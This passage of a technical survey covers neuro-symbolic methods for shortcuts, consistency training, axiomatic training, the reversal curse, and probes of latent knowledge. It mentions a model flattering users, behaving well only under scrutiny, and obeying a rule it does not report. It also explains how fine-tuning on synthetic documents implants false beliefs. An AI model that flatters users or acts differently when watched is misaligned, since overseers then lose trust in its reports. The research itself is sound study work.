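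- A simplified BDD-OIA had six concepts, including pedestrians and red lights, and the actions "stop" and "go". Expert traffic rules served as soft axioms.
- Digit addition used pairs with the smaller digit always first, and soft axioms that favoured this order.
- A sparse version of addition used only the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4.
- A logic task with three handwritten bits had an axiom that 20% of the training examples broke.

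The table gives concept F1 scores in percent, averaged over ten runs. The first column of scores is for a probabilistic reasoning layer without the extra axioms, and the last is for a model trained with full concept labels.

| Task | No extra axioms | Absolute axioms | Soft axioms | Concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 27.9 | 33.0 | 36.2 | 45.6 |
| Addition | 21.3 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 99.1 |
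| Sparse addition | 27.2 | 29.8 | 40.3 | 70.3 |
| Three-bit logic | 77.6 | 52.0 | 78.0 | 100.0 |

On the logic task, soft axioms helped mainly by avoiding the damage that absolute axioms caused. On the driving task, switching off the soft penalties in Song and Hoehndorf's model reduced the score only from 36.2% to 33.2%, so the axioms contributed about three points. Label accuracy on the driving task stayed near 77% for every method, including the one with concept labels, so it did not reflect these differences.

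Addition gave the clearest gain, which came from the axioms about digit order. Without them, the score fell to 26.0%. With them, the model could also recover the digits much better when it combined the network's output with the axioms and its own predicted sum. This combined score averaged 91.5% and exceeded 85% in nine of ten runs. But an extractor can swap the two digits only if it can use both images when reading one of them. Processing the images separately would have prevented the swap without relying on how the researchers arranged the data.

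When Song and Hoehndorf trained the method on sums up to 8 and tested it on sums from 9 to 18, it got 1.4% of the sums right and had a concept F1 score of 7.7%. Deleting soft axioms at random made the results gradually worse, but adding an axiom that favoured a particular shortcut pulled the model towards that shortcut, more strongly as the axiom's weight increased. Good axioms were hard to find. Song and Hoehndorf checked possible axioms against the annotations for all 21 BDD-OIA concepts and none passed, so they used the simplified version. Concept labels were still more effective, giving a score of 89.5% on the addition task without the ordering axioms.

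### Models that report the ambiguity

A team that can't remove a shortcut can try to make the model uncertain about the concepts involved. Ordinary neuro-symbolic models tend to be very confident even when their concepts are wrong. Marconato and colleagues call a model *shortcut-aware* if it is confident about the concepts that the labels and rules determine and uncertain about the rest.

BEARS, which Marconato and others introduced in 2024, trains several concept extractors and rewards them for finding different solutions. Suppose one extractor is correct and another has the swap. Given a pedestrian and no red light, the first assigns all its probability to "pedestrian only" and the second to "red light only". Their average gives each option a probability of 0.5, and both imply "stop", so the car still stops with certainty. An engineer checking the log would see that the model is uncertain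 which of the two is present. If only one meaning of a "green light" concept fit the data, the extractors would make the same predictions for it and the average would stay confident.

Ensembles of 5 to 10 extractors were enough in the published tests, but BEARS multiplies the computation needed for training, and it can miss an ambiguity if all the extractors adopt the same shortcut. Its uncertainty estimates also help choose which concepts people should label when labels are limited. In the 2024 experiments, labelling the concepts with the highest uncertainty under BEARS worked better than using the uncertainty of a single ordinary model.

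NeSyDM, from van Krieken and colleagues, uses a single *diffusion model*. It starts with every concept hidden and reveals the values over several steps, each of which can depend on the values already revealed. In the pedestrian scene, it could first sample "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" with equal probability, then output "red light" only if it had sampled "no pedestrian". One model can therefore represent the same even split as the two extractors. An entropy term in the training objective also encourages the model to spread probability over several readings. According to Marconato and colleagues' overview, which van Krieken co-wrote, NeSyDM matches or improves on BEARS in calibration and in recognising concepts on unfamiliar data.

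### Does independence prevent honest uncertainty?

Most neuro-symbolic models treat the concepts as independent once the image is given, because this makes the sums over combinations much easier to compute. Van Krieken and colleagues argue that the assumption also makes the models overconfident. Their example is the exclusive-or of two handwritten bits, where a model can swap 0 and 1 throughout and still get every label right. Shown a 1 and a 0, a shortcut-aware model would give probability 0.5 each to the readings (1, 0) and (0, 1). A model with independent outputs can represent this uncertainty only by giving each bit probability 0.5, but then all four readings get 0.25 and the correct label gets only 0.5. Training on the labels therefore pushes the model to commit to one reading. They argued in 2024 that independence biases training towards a single solution, determined by the random starting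 weights, and proved in 2025 that it rules out shortcut-awareness for most reasoning layers.

In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires disputed the 2024 conclusion. They argue that the preference for a single solution results from applying neuro-symbolic methods improperly, not from independence.

The two sides can both be partly right, because how training behaves is a different question from what a model can express. Better training can't change the arithmetic of the exclusive-or example, but that arithmetic doesn't rule out every kind of uncertainty. In the earlier hedging example, a model with independent outputs can assign full probability to a pedestrian, leave the red light uncertain and still assign full probability to stopping. Independence causes trouble when the uncertainty links several concepts, as in the swap. BEARS also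 shows that the individual extractors can keep the independence assumption, as long as the system averages their probabilities for whole combinations of concepts.

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, get the uncertainty from one trained model without changing its training. Their method, *orbit-averaging*, lists every renaming of the concepts that leaves the labels unchanged and averages the model's probabilities over them. They tested it on single images of the digits 0 to 5, where the training label gave only the digit's group, which was {0}, {1, 2} or {3, 4, 5}. If a model gives "1" a probability of 0.98 and "2" a probability of 0.02, averaging gives each of them 0.5. The group's total stays the same, so label accuracy can't change.

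The calibration error below is the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy on the five ambiguous digits. The uniform-target loss, from van Krieken and colleagues, trains a model to spread its probability evenly over the readings that fit the label.

| Method | Models | Passes over the data | Label accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1 | 4 | 99.6% | 0.588 |
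| Orbit-averaging | 1 | 4 | 99.6% | 0.013 |
| Uniform-target loss | 1 | 4 | 99.5% | 0.054 |
| NeSyDM | 1 | 4 | 99.3% | 0.049 |
| NeSyDM, longer training | 1 | 40 | 99.7% | 0.021 |
| BEARS | 5 | 20 | 99.7% | 0.102 |

This doesn't settle the dispute about independence, because independence requires at least two concepts and the task has only one. The setup of the comparison also favours orbit-averaging. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf ran the competing methods themselves, and they point out that their method received the exact list of renamings, while BEARS and NeSyDM had to learn their uncertainty in training.

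Orbit-averaging also discards whatever the network had learned about the ambiguous concepts, because it always splits probability evenly within each group. An even split is well calibrated for handwritten digits, which are about equally common. For the driving rule, it would give "pedestrian only", "red light only" and "both" a third of the probability each in every "stop" scene, even on roads where cars stop for red lights far more often than for people.

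## Language models trained on logical rules and stated definitions

A designer can treat a language model's answers to questions as truth values and train the model so that those answers satisfy an axiom. This method uses answers because a language model usually has no output reserved for "dog" or "red light" that a rule could constrain. The designer can also put the axiom, or worked examples of it, into the training text.

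### A loss on the answers to related questions

In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) apply the semantic loss to a model's answers. To estimate the probability that the model counts a statement as true, they ask it a question such as "Is a daffodil a flower?" and use the probability that the next word is "yes" or an equivalent. One of their axioms is that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. Suppose the model gives "a daffodil is a flower" a probability of 0.9 and "a daffodil is mortal" a probability of 0.3.

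| Flower | Mortal | Probability | Obeys the axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.27 | yes |
| yes | no | 0.63 | no |
| no | yes | 0.03 | yes |
| no | no | 0.07 | yes |

The probabilities of the three rows that satisfy the axiom add up to 0.37, so the loss is −ln 0.37 = 0.99. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of "mortal" and also by lowering that of "flower", which moves the model towards satisfying the axiom vacuously. Calanzone and colleagues therefore combine the axiom with the fact that a daffodil is a flower. Only the first row satisfies both, so the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and training raises the probability of both answers.

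*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) measures the information in a formula. It counts the combinations of truth values that satisfy the formula and converts their share of all combinations into bits. An axiom that states an implication holds in three of four combinations, so it carries −log₂(3/4) = 0.42 bits. The known fact alone carries 1 bit, and the axiom and the fact together hold in one of four combinations, which is 2 bits. The axiom therefore adds 1 bit when the fact is known, compared with 0.42 bits when it is not.

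Richardson and colleagues used this kind of chance correction to test models that were not trained on rules. The models did poorly on negation, mutual exclusion and agreement between paraphrases, and larger models satisfied some of the rules less often than smaller ones.

### Facts and rules outside the training set

Calanzone and colleagues trained models they call LoCo-LMs on data from BeliefBank, a collection of simple statements marked true or false. They trained on up to 1,072 facts about 7 entities and tested on 12,636 facts about 85 entities. The rules came from 2,224 general implications.

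The first model was Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. In one test, training left out the facts that appear only as conclusions of a rule, so the model had to derive them. Training with the logical loss raised the F1 score for facts from 81% to 96%, and the share of implications that the model's answers respected from 83% to 99%. ConCoRD, which uses a logic solver to correct the model's answers without changing the model, scored 91% on both. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts reduced the F1 score to 3%, because about 90% of the facts are false and the model learned to call nearly everything false. When training included 75% of all the facts, ordinary fine-tuning did as well as the logical loss, so the rules are most useful when labels are scarce.

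The second experiment compared several rules using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. A negation rule requires opposite answers to a statement and its negation. A reverse implication starts from the denial of the conclusion, so "flowers are mortal" becomes "whatever is not mortal is not a flower." The table gives percentage scores on the test facts. The average also includes two measures of agreement among the model's answers.

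| Model | Facts (F1) | Implication | Reverse implication | Negation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27 | 45 | 47 | 34 | 41 |
| Llama 2 70B | 47 | 69 | 81 | 13 | 55 |
| 7B, trained on facts only | 21 | 42 | 30 | 10 | 35 |
| 7B, negation rule | 22 | 50 | 72 | 48 | 46 |
| 7B, implications with known facts | 98 | 98 | 52 | 1 | 66 |
| 7B, all of these rules | 75 | 79 | 84 | 82 | 80 |

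The model trained on implications answered factual questions almost perfectly, but in 99% of cases it gave the same answer to a statement and its negation. It would accept both "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird", or reject both. It had learned to answer questions in the form it was trained on without learning how "not" changes the answer. Adding the negation rule mostly fixed this but lowered the score on facts by 23 points. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, rose from 52 to 62, although Calanzone and colleagues conclude that their training doesn't harm fluency.

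Another experiment tested whether properties pass from a class to its members. Training used 1,227 rules about six classes, including dogs, mammals and boats, and the test covered 432 narrower kinds within those classes. The F1 score for facts rose from 21% to 72% and implication consistency from 41% to 80%, but consistency on reverse implications fell from 84% to 59%.

A third test used rules from EntailmentBank, where several statements about science jointly support a conclusion. For example, melting ice undergoes a phase change and phase changes don't alter mass, so the mass of the ice stays the same. LoCo-LMs trained on implications from BeliefBank, alone or with the other rules, respected more of these inferences than the original model. But every statement in this test is true, and the score penalizes a model only when it accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion. A model that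 gave the same answer to everything, whether "yes" or "no", would therefore get a perfect score. The result is weak evidence that the models had learned to reason over several steps.

### Consistency as a general goal, and consistent falsehoods

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train language models for self-consistency in general. Standard training scores each answer separately, and some faults appear only when one compares answers. A model that agrees with whatever opinion the user has just expressed can look reasonable in every single conversation. They propose a function φ that looks at two or more questions with their answers and returns 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they don't. Training then maximises

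ordinary training score + λ × average of φ

where λ sets the importance of consistency. They also describe versions that treat consistency as an absolute requirement or move the model towards the nearest consistent set of answers. The same function covers paraphrases, logical consequences and symmetry, as well as whether a model's description of its own behaviour matches what it does. The practical appeal is that another language model can often judge whether two answers agree, even when nobody has the correct answer.

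This is also the proposal's main weakness, because a consistent set of answers can be consistently false. Suppose a model answers that an albatross is a fish and an animal, is not a bird and cannot fly. These answers satisfy "every fish is an animal", "nothing is both a fish and a bird" and the negation rule, so training on consistency alone would not penalize any of them. If the model starts with one correct answer among several false ones, training could even make the correct answer false, since changing it might be the easiest way to remove the contradiction.

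Pres and colleagues warn that a model trained for consistency might become so cautious that it never contradicts itself, which would be a form of vacuous satisfaction. It might also follow a coherent but harmful policy, such as behaving well only under scrutiny. They cite Africa and Mani (2026), who found that consistency training can make a model flatter users more. They propose continuing to train on correct answers or human feedback alongside the consistency term. In the albatross example, a single label identifying the albatross as a bird would contradict the false set of answers, and consistency could then spread the correction to the others. LoCo-LMs work this way when their axioms include known facts.

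### Worked examples of an axiom

The simplest way to put an axiom into text is to write out many cases of it. In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) did this for transitivity, the axiom that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. A typical training example reads "X1 causes X2. X2 causes X3. Does X1 cause X3? Yes." The answer is "yes" if the claim follows from repeated use of the axiom and "no" otherwise.

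They trained a network with 67 million parameters from scratch on about 175,000 examples and no ordinary language, so it couldn't have learned the axiom elsewhere. The training chains had 3 to 6 variables with random names. In one training set every arrow pointed forward, and in two others some arrows were reversed at random, as in "X causes Y. Z causes Y."

The reversed arrows mattered a lot. The hardest combined test shuffled the sentences, reversed some arrows and used up to 9 variables. The table gives the percent accuracy of each model's best version, and guessing would score 50%. GPT-4, the strongest model in the comparison, answered without examples.

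| Model | 3 variables | 6 variables | 9 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on forward chains only | 78 | 65 | 61 |
| Trained with some arrows reversed | 100 | 86 | 76 |
| GPT-4 | 99 | 85 | 90 |

Vashishtha and colleagues also tested chains of up to 15 variables, and report that the network trained with reversed arrows continued to do well. On branching graphs, which were absent from its training data, its accuracy fell from 88% with 5 variables to 68% with 12. A network that had learned the axiom as an exact procedure would not lose accuracy as the graphs grew, so this one seems to have learned an approximation that works best near the training examples. They also describe completely reversed chains as absent from training, but one of the two mixed training sets contained around 12,000 of them, so that test departs less from the training data than they suggest.

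Fine-tuning an existing language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on the same transitivity examples raised its F1 score from 18% to 37% on Corr2Cause, a test of inferring causes from correlations, though its accuracy rose only from 67% to 70%. Vashishtha and colleagues also trained models on d-separation, a rule for determining from a causal graph which variables are independent once others are known. On yes-or-no questions about d-separation from another benchmark, accuracy rose from 60% to 70% according to their results table, though they give the starting point as 30% in their introduction. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose from 33% to 50%.

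Nothing in the small network's training connected the word "causes", one of 69 items in its vocabulary, to actual causation. Replacing "causes" with "is an ancestor of" throughout the training text would change neither the training nor any answer. As in Newman's objection to Russell, the network learned only a structure, in this case how to follow arrows in a graph. Llama 3.1 differs because its earlier training included text about smoking, rain and falling dominoes. Any connection it has between the word "causes" and actual causation comes from that text, and the axiom examples only affect how the model reasons with the word.

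### The reversal curse

Transitivity combines two statements, but models can also fail to reverse a single one. Suppose a model trains on the invented sentence "Maren Oduya is the composer of *Glass Tides*". It learns to complete the sentence but may fail when asked who composed *Glass Tides*. The reversal is valid because the sentence expresses an identity, and identity is symmetric, so if A is B then B is A. The word "is" doesn't always express identity, as in "a dog is an animal", which can't be reversed. Berglund and colleagues (2024) named this failure the *reversal curse*.

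*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) attributes the reversal curse to the direction of training. Most language models learn to predict each word from the words before it, so the training sentence strengthens the step from Oduya to *Glass Tides* but does not directly strengthen the step back. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) gives a proof for a simplified one-layer model whose weights for forward and reverse questions are in separate blocks of a matrix. Training on forward statements alone leaves the reverse block at zero, so the correct name scores the same as every wrong name and the model can only guess.

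Several remedies now work, some by adding reversed text to the training data and others by hiding words at random and training the model to fill them in from the text on both sides. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two kinds of fill-in training on four benchmarks and examined the models' internal representations. The models could reverse a statement only if training explicitly required them to predict the first-named item, Oduya in this example.

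They found little evidence that the successful models had a single representation of each fact that served both directions. Distances between activations, and linear probes trained on those activations, were instead consistent with the model storing the forward and reverse versions as separate entries. Such a model satisfies the symmetry axiom on facts it was trained on in both directions, without needing a rule that links the two entries. If so, correcting one entry might leave the other unchanged. The evidence is correlational, and a probe can miss a shared representation in a form it wasn't built to detect.

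### Documents that assert a claim

In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, one language model writes many news articles, textbook passages, scripts and other texts that assume a claim is true, and a second model trains on them as if they were ordinary text. Researchers usually choose false claims, because a model that repeats a true one may have known it already.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked how deeply such claims take hold. They tested three things:

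- In behaviour, they checked whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, including estimates several steps removed from it.
- Under challenge, they checked whether the model keeps to the claim when someone disputes it or when the model examines its own answer.
- Inside the activations, they used linear probes to check whether the model represents the claim in the way it represents statements it already treats as true.

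Claims taught through synthetic documents often passed these tests, while putting a claim in the prompt or editing a few of the model's weights did not instill it as deeply. The documents failed for claims that contradict basic knowledge about the world. The model could repeat such a claim, but it abandoned the claim more easily when challenged, and probes could distinguish it from genuine knowledge. An axiom about familiar things would conflict with the rest of a model's knowledge in the same way.

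*Believe It or Not* reports that making the documents consistent and having them state the claim directly helped implant a belief more than making them realistic. Slocum and colleagues tested this by starting with poor documents that contradicted one another, mentioned the claim only vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]", then having the model Claude revise them with a different aim each time. The apparent credibility of the source had little effect, and replacing technical terms with everyday language somewhat weakened the belief. For teaching a definition, this suggests repeating it plainly, avoiding contradictions and spending less effort on making the text realistic.

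*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a variant meant to make the model adopt a claim only when a tag is present. The model is trained on 200 to 500 documents per claim, each preceded by a tagged statement of the claim. This worked better than stating the claim in the prompt of a model without this training. But the trained model gave up the claim when a user argued against it over several turns, and did so more readily than models trained in the ordinary way on 10,000 documents about one claim. The difference in the number of documents may explain part of the gap.

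A claim also has consequences that the documents don't state. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses probes to look for changes in a model's confidence in such consequences. For example, a model trained on the claim that astronomers discovered a new planet in 2025 should also become more confident that astronomy textbooks will be updated in 2026, if it has taken in the claim. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* examined training on conversations that express liberal or conservative beliefs instead of invented facts. The training affected a model's answers less as questions moved further in meaning from the training topics, but it still affected the results of a separate test of gender bias.

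Developers can also teach principles through text. Anthropic added a training stage based on a Model Spec, a document that describes how a model should behave. Two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values if this stage used different Model Specs. Stated principles can therefore determine which of several lessons a model draws from the same examples. The method also substantially reduced harmful actions by models working as agents. But better conduct alone doesn't establish that a model's internal concept of honesty, for example, matches the one in the document.

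All of these experiments start from models that already use words such as "planet" in millions of contexts. The documents change what the model accepts about planets without having to create the concept, so their success is weak evidence that text alone could ground a new concept.

### A ban that models obey but do not report

In the experiments above, the training text states the rule or the claim. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on a rule that the text never mentions. The rule banned garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar from recipes. The data covered 900 dishes for training and 100 for testing.

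Agarwal compared two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trained on its own recipes after a program had replaced each banned ingredient with a substitute, such as olive oil for butter. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote several recipes for each dish and was rewarded for the share of the five banned ingredients that each recipe left out. Agarwal then tested the models on a benchmark with four kinds of question. The figures for the trained models are averages over three runs.

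| Question | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would you use? (leaves out all five) | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| What would a professional chef use? (includes at least one) | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| What would a chef use that you would avoid? (banned ingredients named, out of 5) | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| You have been trained to avoid some ingredients; which? (names at least one) | 65% | 19% | 19% |

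After training, the models followed the ban, but they also stopped mentioning the ingredients when asked about other cooks. Agarwal concludes that they had learned to suppress certain words in any context, rather than a rule about their own cooking. Reinforcement learning damaged the answers about other cooks more than supervised training did, possibly because its reward depended only on the absence of five ingredients, while the supervised examples were complete, normal recipes.

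Agarwal tried to teach the distinction directly by rewarding the model for leaving the banned ingredients out of its own recipes and for including them in a chef's. The two rewards conflicted throughout training, and the model ended up using the banned ingredients nearly everywhere, with obedience falling to 3%. Another attempt added 20 examples, about 2% of the supervised training data, in which the model lists its five banned ingredients. The reporting score stayed at 0.16, and obedience fell from 90% to 78%.

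The original model had no ban to report, so the fall from 0.48 to 0.16 and 0.07 does not show a loss of self-knowledge. That model named a banned ingredient in 65% of its answers to the fourth question although nobody had trained it to avoid anything, so it must have been guessing from common ingredients. The maximum score of 5 is also impossible for many dishes. If a traditional recipe contains butter and sugar but none of the other three, a perfect answer to the third question scores 2. The experiment does establish that the trained models obeyed the ban and almost never listed it, even though their scores could have been higher.

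These measurements are all of output, so they don't establish whether training changed the model's concepts. In a model that never writes "garlic", training may have changed only the last steps before the word appears and left the internal representation of garlic intact. The model may also represent the ban in a way that its answers don't reveal. Agarwal looked for such a representation using probes that predict, from activations before the model starts writing, which ingredients the recipe will leave out. The best probe was 83.8% accurate, compared with 77.4% for always predicting the more common outcome for each ingredient and 87.8% for predicting from the model's own answer to "what would you use?"

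The published figures don't support Agarwal's inference that the trained models still have access to the ban and fail only at listing it. Garlic appeared in 81% of the recipes used for the probes, but a model that leaves out all five ingredients in about 90% of its recipes can use garlic in at most about 10%. The probed recipes probably came from a model that did not obey the ban, perhaps the original one. If so, neither the probe nor the self-report is evidence of how an obedient model represents the ban.

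Even if the model had obeyed the ban, the probe could have succeeded by recognising the cuisine, as Agarwal acknowledges. A Scandinavian salmon dish, for example, contains no soy sauce with or without a ban. The probe's advantage came almost entirely from soy sauce and sugar, whose use varies most from dish to dish. Agarwal suggests repeating the test with a ban on an outdated command in computer code, because the task itself shows whether a programmer would otherwise have used the command.

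## Axioms applied to a model's internal activations

A language model's answers can satisfy a rule without revealing what happened to its concepts, so some researchers apply axioms to its activations. They either search a trained model's activations for a direction that satisfies an axiom, or train a network until changing an activation has the effect a stated rule predicts. Both approaches need a criterion for when a pattern of activations represents a proposition such as "the light is red".

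### When a network encodes a proposition

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation*, base their criterion on the states a network settles into. A state is the list of values of the network's units. An *encoding function* maps each state to one or more assignments of true and false to the symbols in the axioms. In the simplest scheme, each unit stands for one statement, and a value of 1 means "true". Some networks settle into a single state and others cycle through several, so the criterion covers every state the network keeps returning to or approaching. Let M be the set of all truth assignments these states represent, and let L be a set of axioms.

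- The network is a *neural model* of L if M is not empty and every assignment in M makes L true.
- It is a *semantic encoding* of L if, in addition, a statement is true throughout M exactly when it follows from L.

One example has two units, A and B, which update together. Each unit starts from 2, subtracts 1 if it was on and 1.5 if the other unit was on, and turns on if the result is at least 0. If both units are off, both results are 2 and both turn on. If both are on, both results are −0.5 and both turn off. If only one is on, the results are 1 and 0.5, so both turn on. From any start, the network ends up alternating between "both on" and "both off". These are the only two assignments that make "A if and only if B" true, so the network is a semantic encoding of that axiom. A network that stayed with both units on would only be a neural model, because "A" would be true throughout M without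 following from the axiom.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez don't discuss the driving rule, but their definition applies to it if M covers the states that the network reaches for different images. The correct model and the model with swapped concepts both reach all four combinations of "pedestrian", "red light" and "stop" that the rule allows, so both meet the stricter criterion and are semantic encodings of the rule. The model that reports every reason to stop as a red light is only a neural model, because "there is never a pedestrian" is true throughout M.

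The definition also depends on the encoding function. If any function is allowed, even a network with a single stable state encodes every consistent set of axioms, because one can let that state stand for all the assignments that make the axioms true. Odense and d'Avila Garcez compare this to another argument of Putnam's, that any physical system implements any automaton if their states can be matched freely. They conclude that the encoding function must preserve some structure, but they leave the exact requirement open because it depends on the logic and the network.

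### A search for truth with one axiom

A language model might represent that a statement is false and still output it, for example because the statement is a common misconception in its training text. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for such a representation without using any labels. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), relies on the axiom that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. It works on yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" in four steps:

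1. Write two versions of each question, x+ with the answer "Yes" and x− with the answer "No".
2. Run both versions through the language model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. Otherwise a probe could satisfy the axiom just by detecting the last word.
4. Train a linear probe p, which turns an activation into a number between 0 and 1, to minimise the average of

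[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet this condition, so the second term adds a penalty of 0.25 in that case. With outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The language model doesn't change.

On ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 83.7% for a probe trained on labels and 67.2% for the models' own answers, after an adjustment that made the models choose both answers equally often. These averages exclude one of the six models tested, which had already trained on most of the questions. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models,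 so this evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

The axiom doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". A probe that classifies every truth as false and every falsehood as true satisfies it just as well. Burns and colleagues scored both readings and kept the better one. They suggest that sentences with "and" could show which reading is right without labels. Joining a true statement to a false one gives a false statement, which the reversed probe would classify as true even though it classifies one of the two parts as false. In practice, people still use labels to choose the reading. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting made-up answers, includes CCS and uses labels only for this choice.

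### Why any yes-or-no feature fits the axiom

Burns and colleagues expected few other features of a language model to satisfy these conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions does. Let h be such a feature, for instance 1 if the question mentions a cat and 0 if it doesn't. Take a probe that outputs h for the "Yes" version and 1 − h for the "No" version. The loss is then

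[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0

The second term is zero because either h or 1 − h is 0. CCS predicts "yes" when the average of p(x+) and 1 − p(x−) is above 0.5, and here that average is h. The probe therefore has zero loss, but its answers depend only on whether the question mentions a cat.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any way of sorting the questions into two groups, there is another probe that sorts them that way with the same loss. The new probe matches the original, except that it replaces both probabilities with 1 minus their value on every question where the original disagrees with the sorting. The proof uses a corrected loss, because the original one slightly favours low probabilities. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 have an original loss of 0.05, but replacing them with 0.1 and 0.8 lowers it to 0.02.

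These theorems show that such probes exist, but there may be no linear one, and training may not find any of them. To track h, the probe has to give opposite outputs for two texts that differ only in the answer. Suppose a model's activation were the sum of one vector for the feature and another for the answer. Step 3 would remove the answer's vector, leaving both versions with the same activation, so the probe would give them the same output. A linear probe can therefore track h only if the activations also represent how the feature and the answer combine.

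### Planted distractors

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether this happens in real models. They mainly used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points. In the first test, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and each prompt ended at random with either "Banana" or "Shed". On these prompts, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%, and many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. The activations must therefore have represented the combination of the random word and the answer.

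In a more realistic test, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave her randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. This doesn't establish that the probes had found a representation of her beliefs because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, a feature that registers whether the word "positive" or "negative" occurs twice would give the same result.

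The third test avoids that objection because Alice's opinion never appears in the text to be classified. In the prompt, Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave wrong answers about companies, as Alice would, while performing well on other topics. Two other unsupervised methods still mostly gave the right topic.

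The axiom may not explain why CCS works when it does. One of those other methods uses *principal component analysis* to find the direction along which the difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations varies most across questions. It has no term for consistency, but its predictions agreed with those of CCS more often than their accuracies alone would explain. Farquhar and colleagues also cite Emmons, who calculated from the original results that this method is about 97–98% as effective as CCS. Comparing a statement with its negation seems to account for most of CCS's effectiveness, with the loss adding little.

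More axioms would rule out random words, but if a language model represents what Alice believes, her beliefs can also obey the rules for "not", "and" and "if". Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect future methods to have similar problems, since predicting internet text probably requires representing the beliefs of many kinds of people.

### Replies and later results

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses the distractors by grouping the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. If the clusters match "Banana" and "Shed", this removes the difference that the probe would otherwise find. The method depends on the distractor forming clusters, and it gives no general way to distinguish what a model believes from what it represents someone else as believing.

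*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) replaces probe training with a linear problem that can be solved directly. This method performs about as well as CCS and doesn't depend on the random starting point, which had determined whether a probe found Alice's answers or the correct ones. The paper also confirms earlier findings that models represent truth together with *polarity*, meaning whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can therefore pick up a mixture of the two and fail on sentences with "not". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that such failures depend more on the language model than on the kind of probe.

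*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses a different axiom for tasks that compare two items: if A is better than B, then B is not better than A. On one task where language models far outperform people, five human annotators' answers obeyed this axiom perfectly but were right only 60% of the time on the test set. The paper also includes a task that its method was bound to fail, in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and the method did no better than guessing because neither the model's idea of a good poem nor the axiom favored poems that mention the sun.

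*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) compared a wider range of methods on school maths problems with an added distractor. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the distractor was sycophancy (agreement with the user). Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when it was punctuation, and within 2 when it was grammatical tense. The paper attributes this difference to sycophancy being a more prominent feature in the model. Most methods also followed the most prominent feature regardless of which feature the prompt asked for. These results support Farquhar and colleagues' diagnosis, but also suggest that minor distractors often reduce accuracy only slightly.

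### Training with swapped activations

A probe can also find information that the network never uses. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, avoid this by constraining what an activation does. Their method, *interchange intervention training*, starts with a *causal model*, a small program that computes the answer through named variables. The designer assigns each variable to a group of units in the network. Training runs the network on two inputs, the base and the source, and copies the activations of one variable's units from the source run into the base run. The loss penalizes any difference between the network's output and the causal model's output under the same swap. If the loss reaches zero for every pair of inputs, the network matches the causal model under all such swaps.

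For the driving rule, the causal model's variables are "pedestrian" and "red light", and its output is the action. Suppose the base image shows an empty road and the source image shows only a pedestrian. In the causal model, copying "pedestrian" from the source to the base changes the output from "go" to "stop". The swapped network's "pedestrian" output is off for the source image, so the network still outputs "go" after the copy, and training penalises it.

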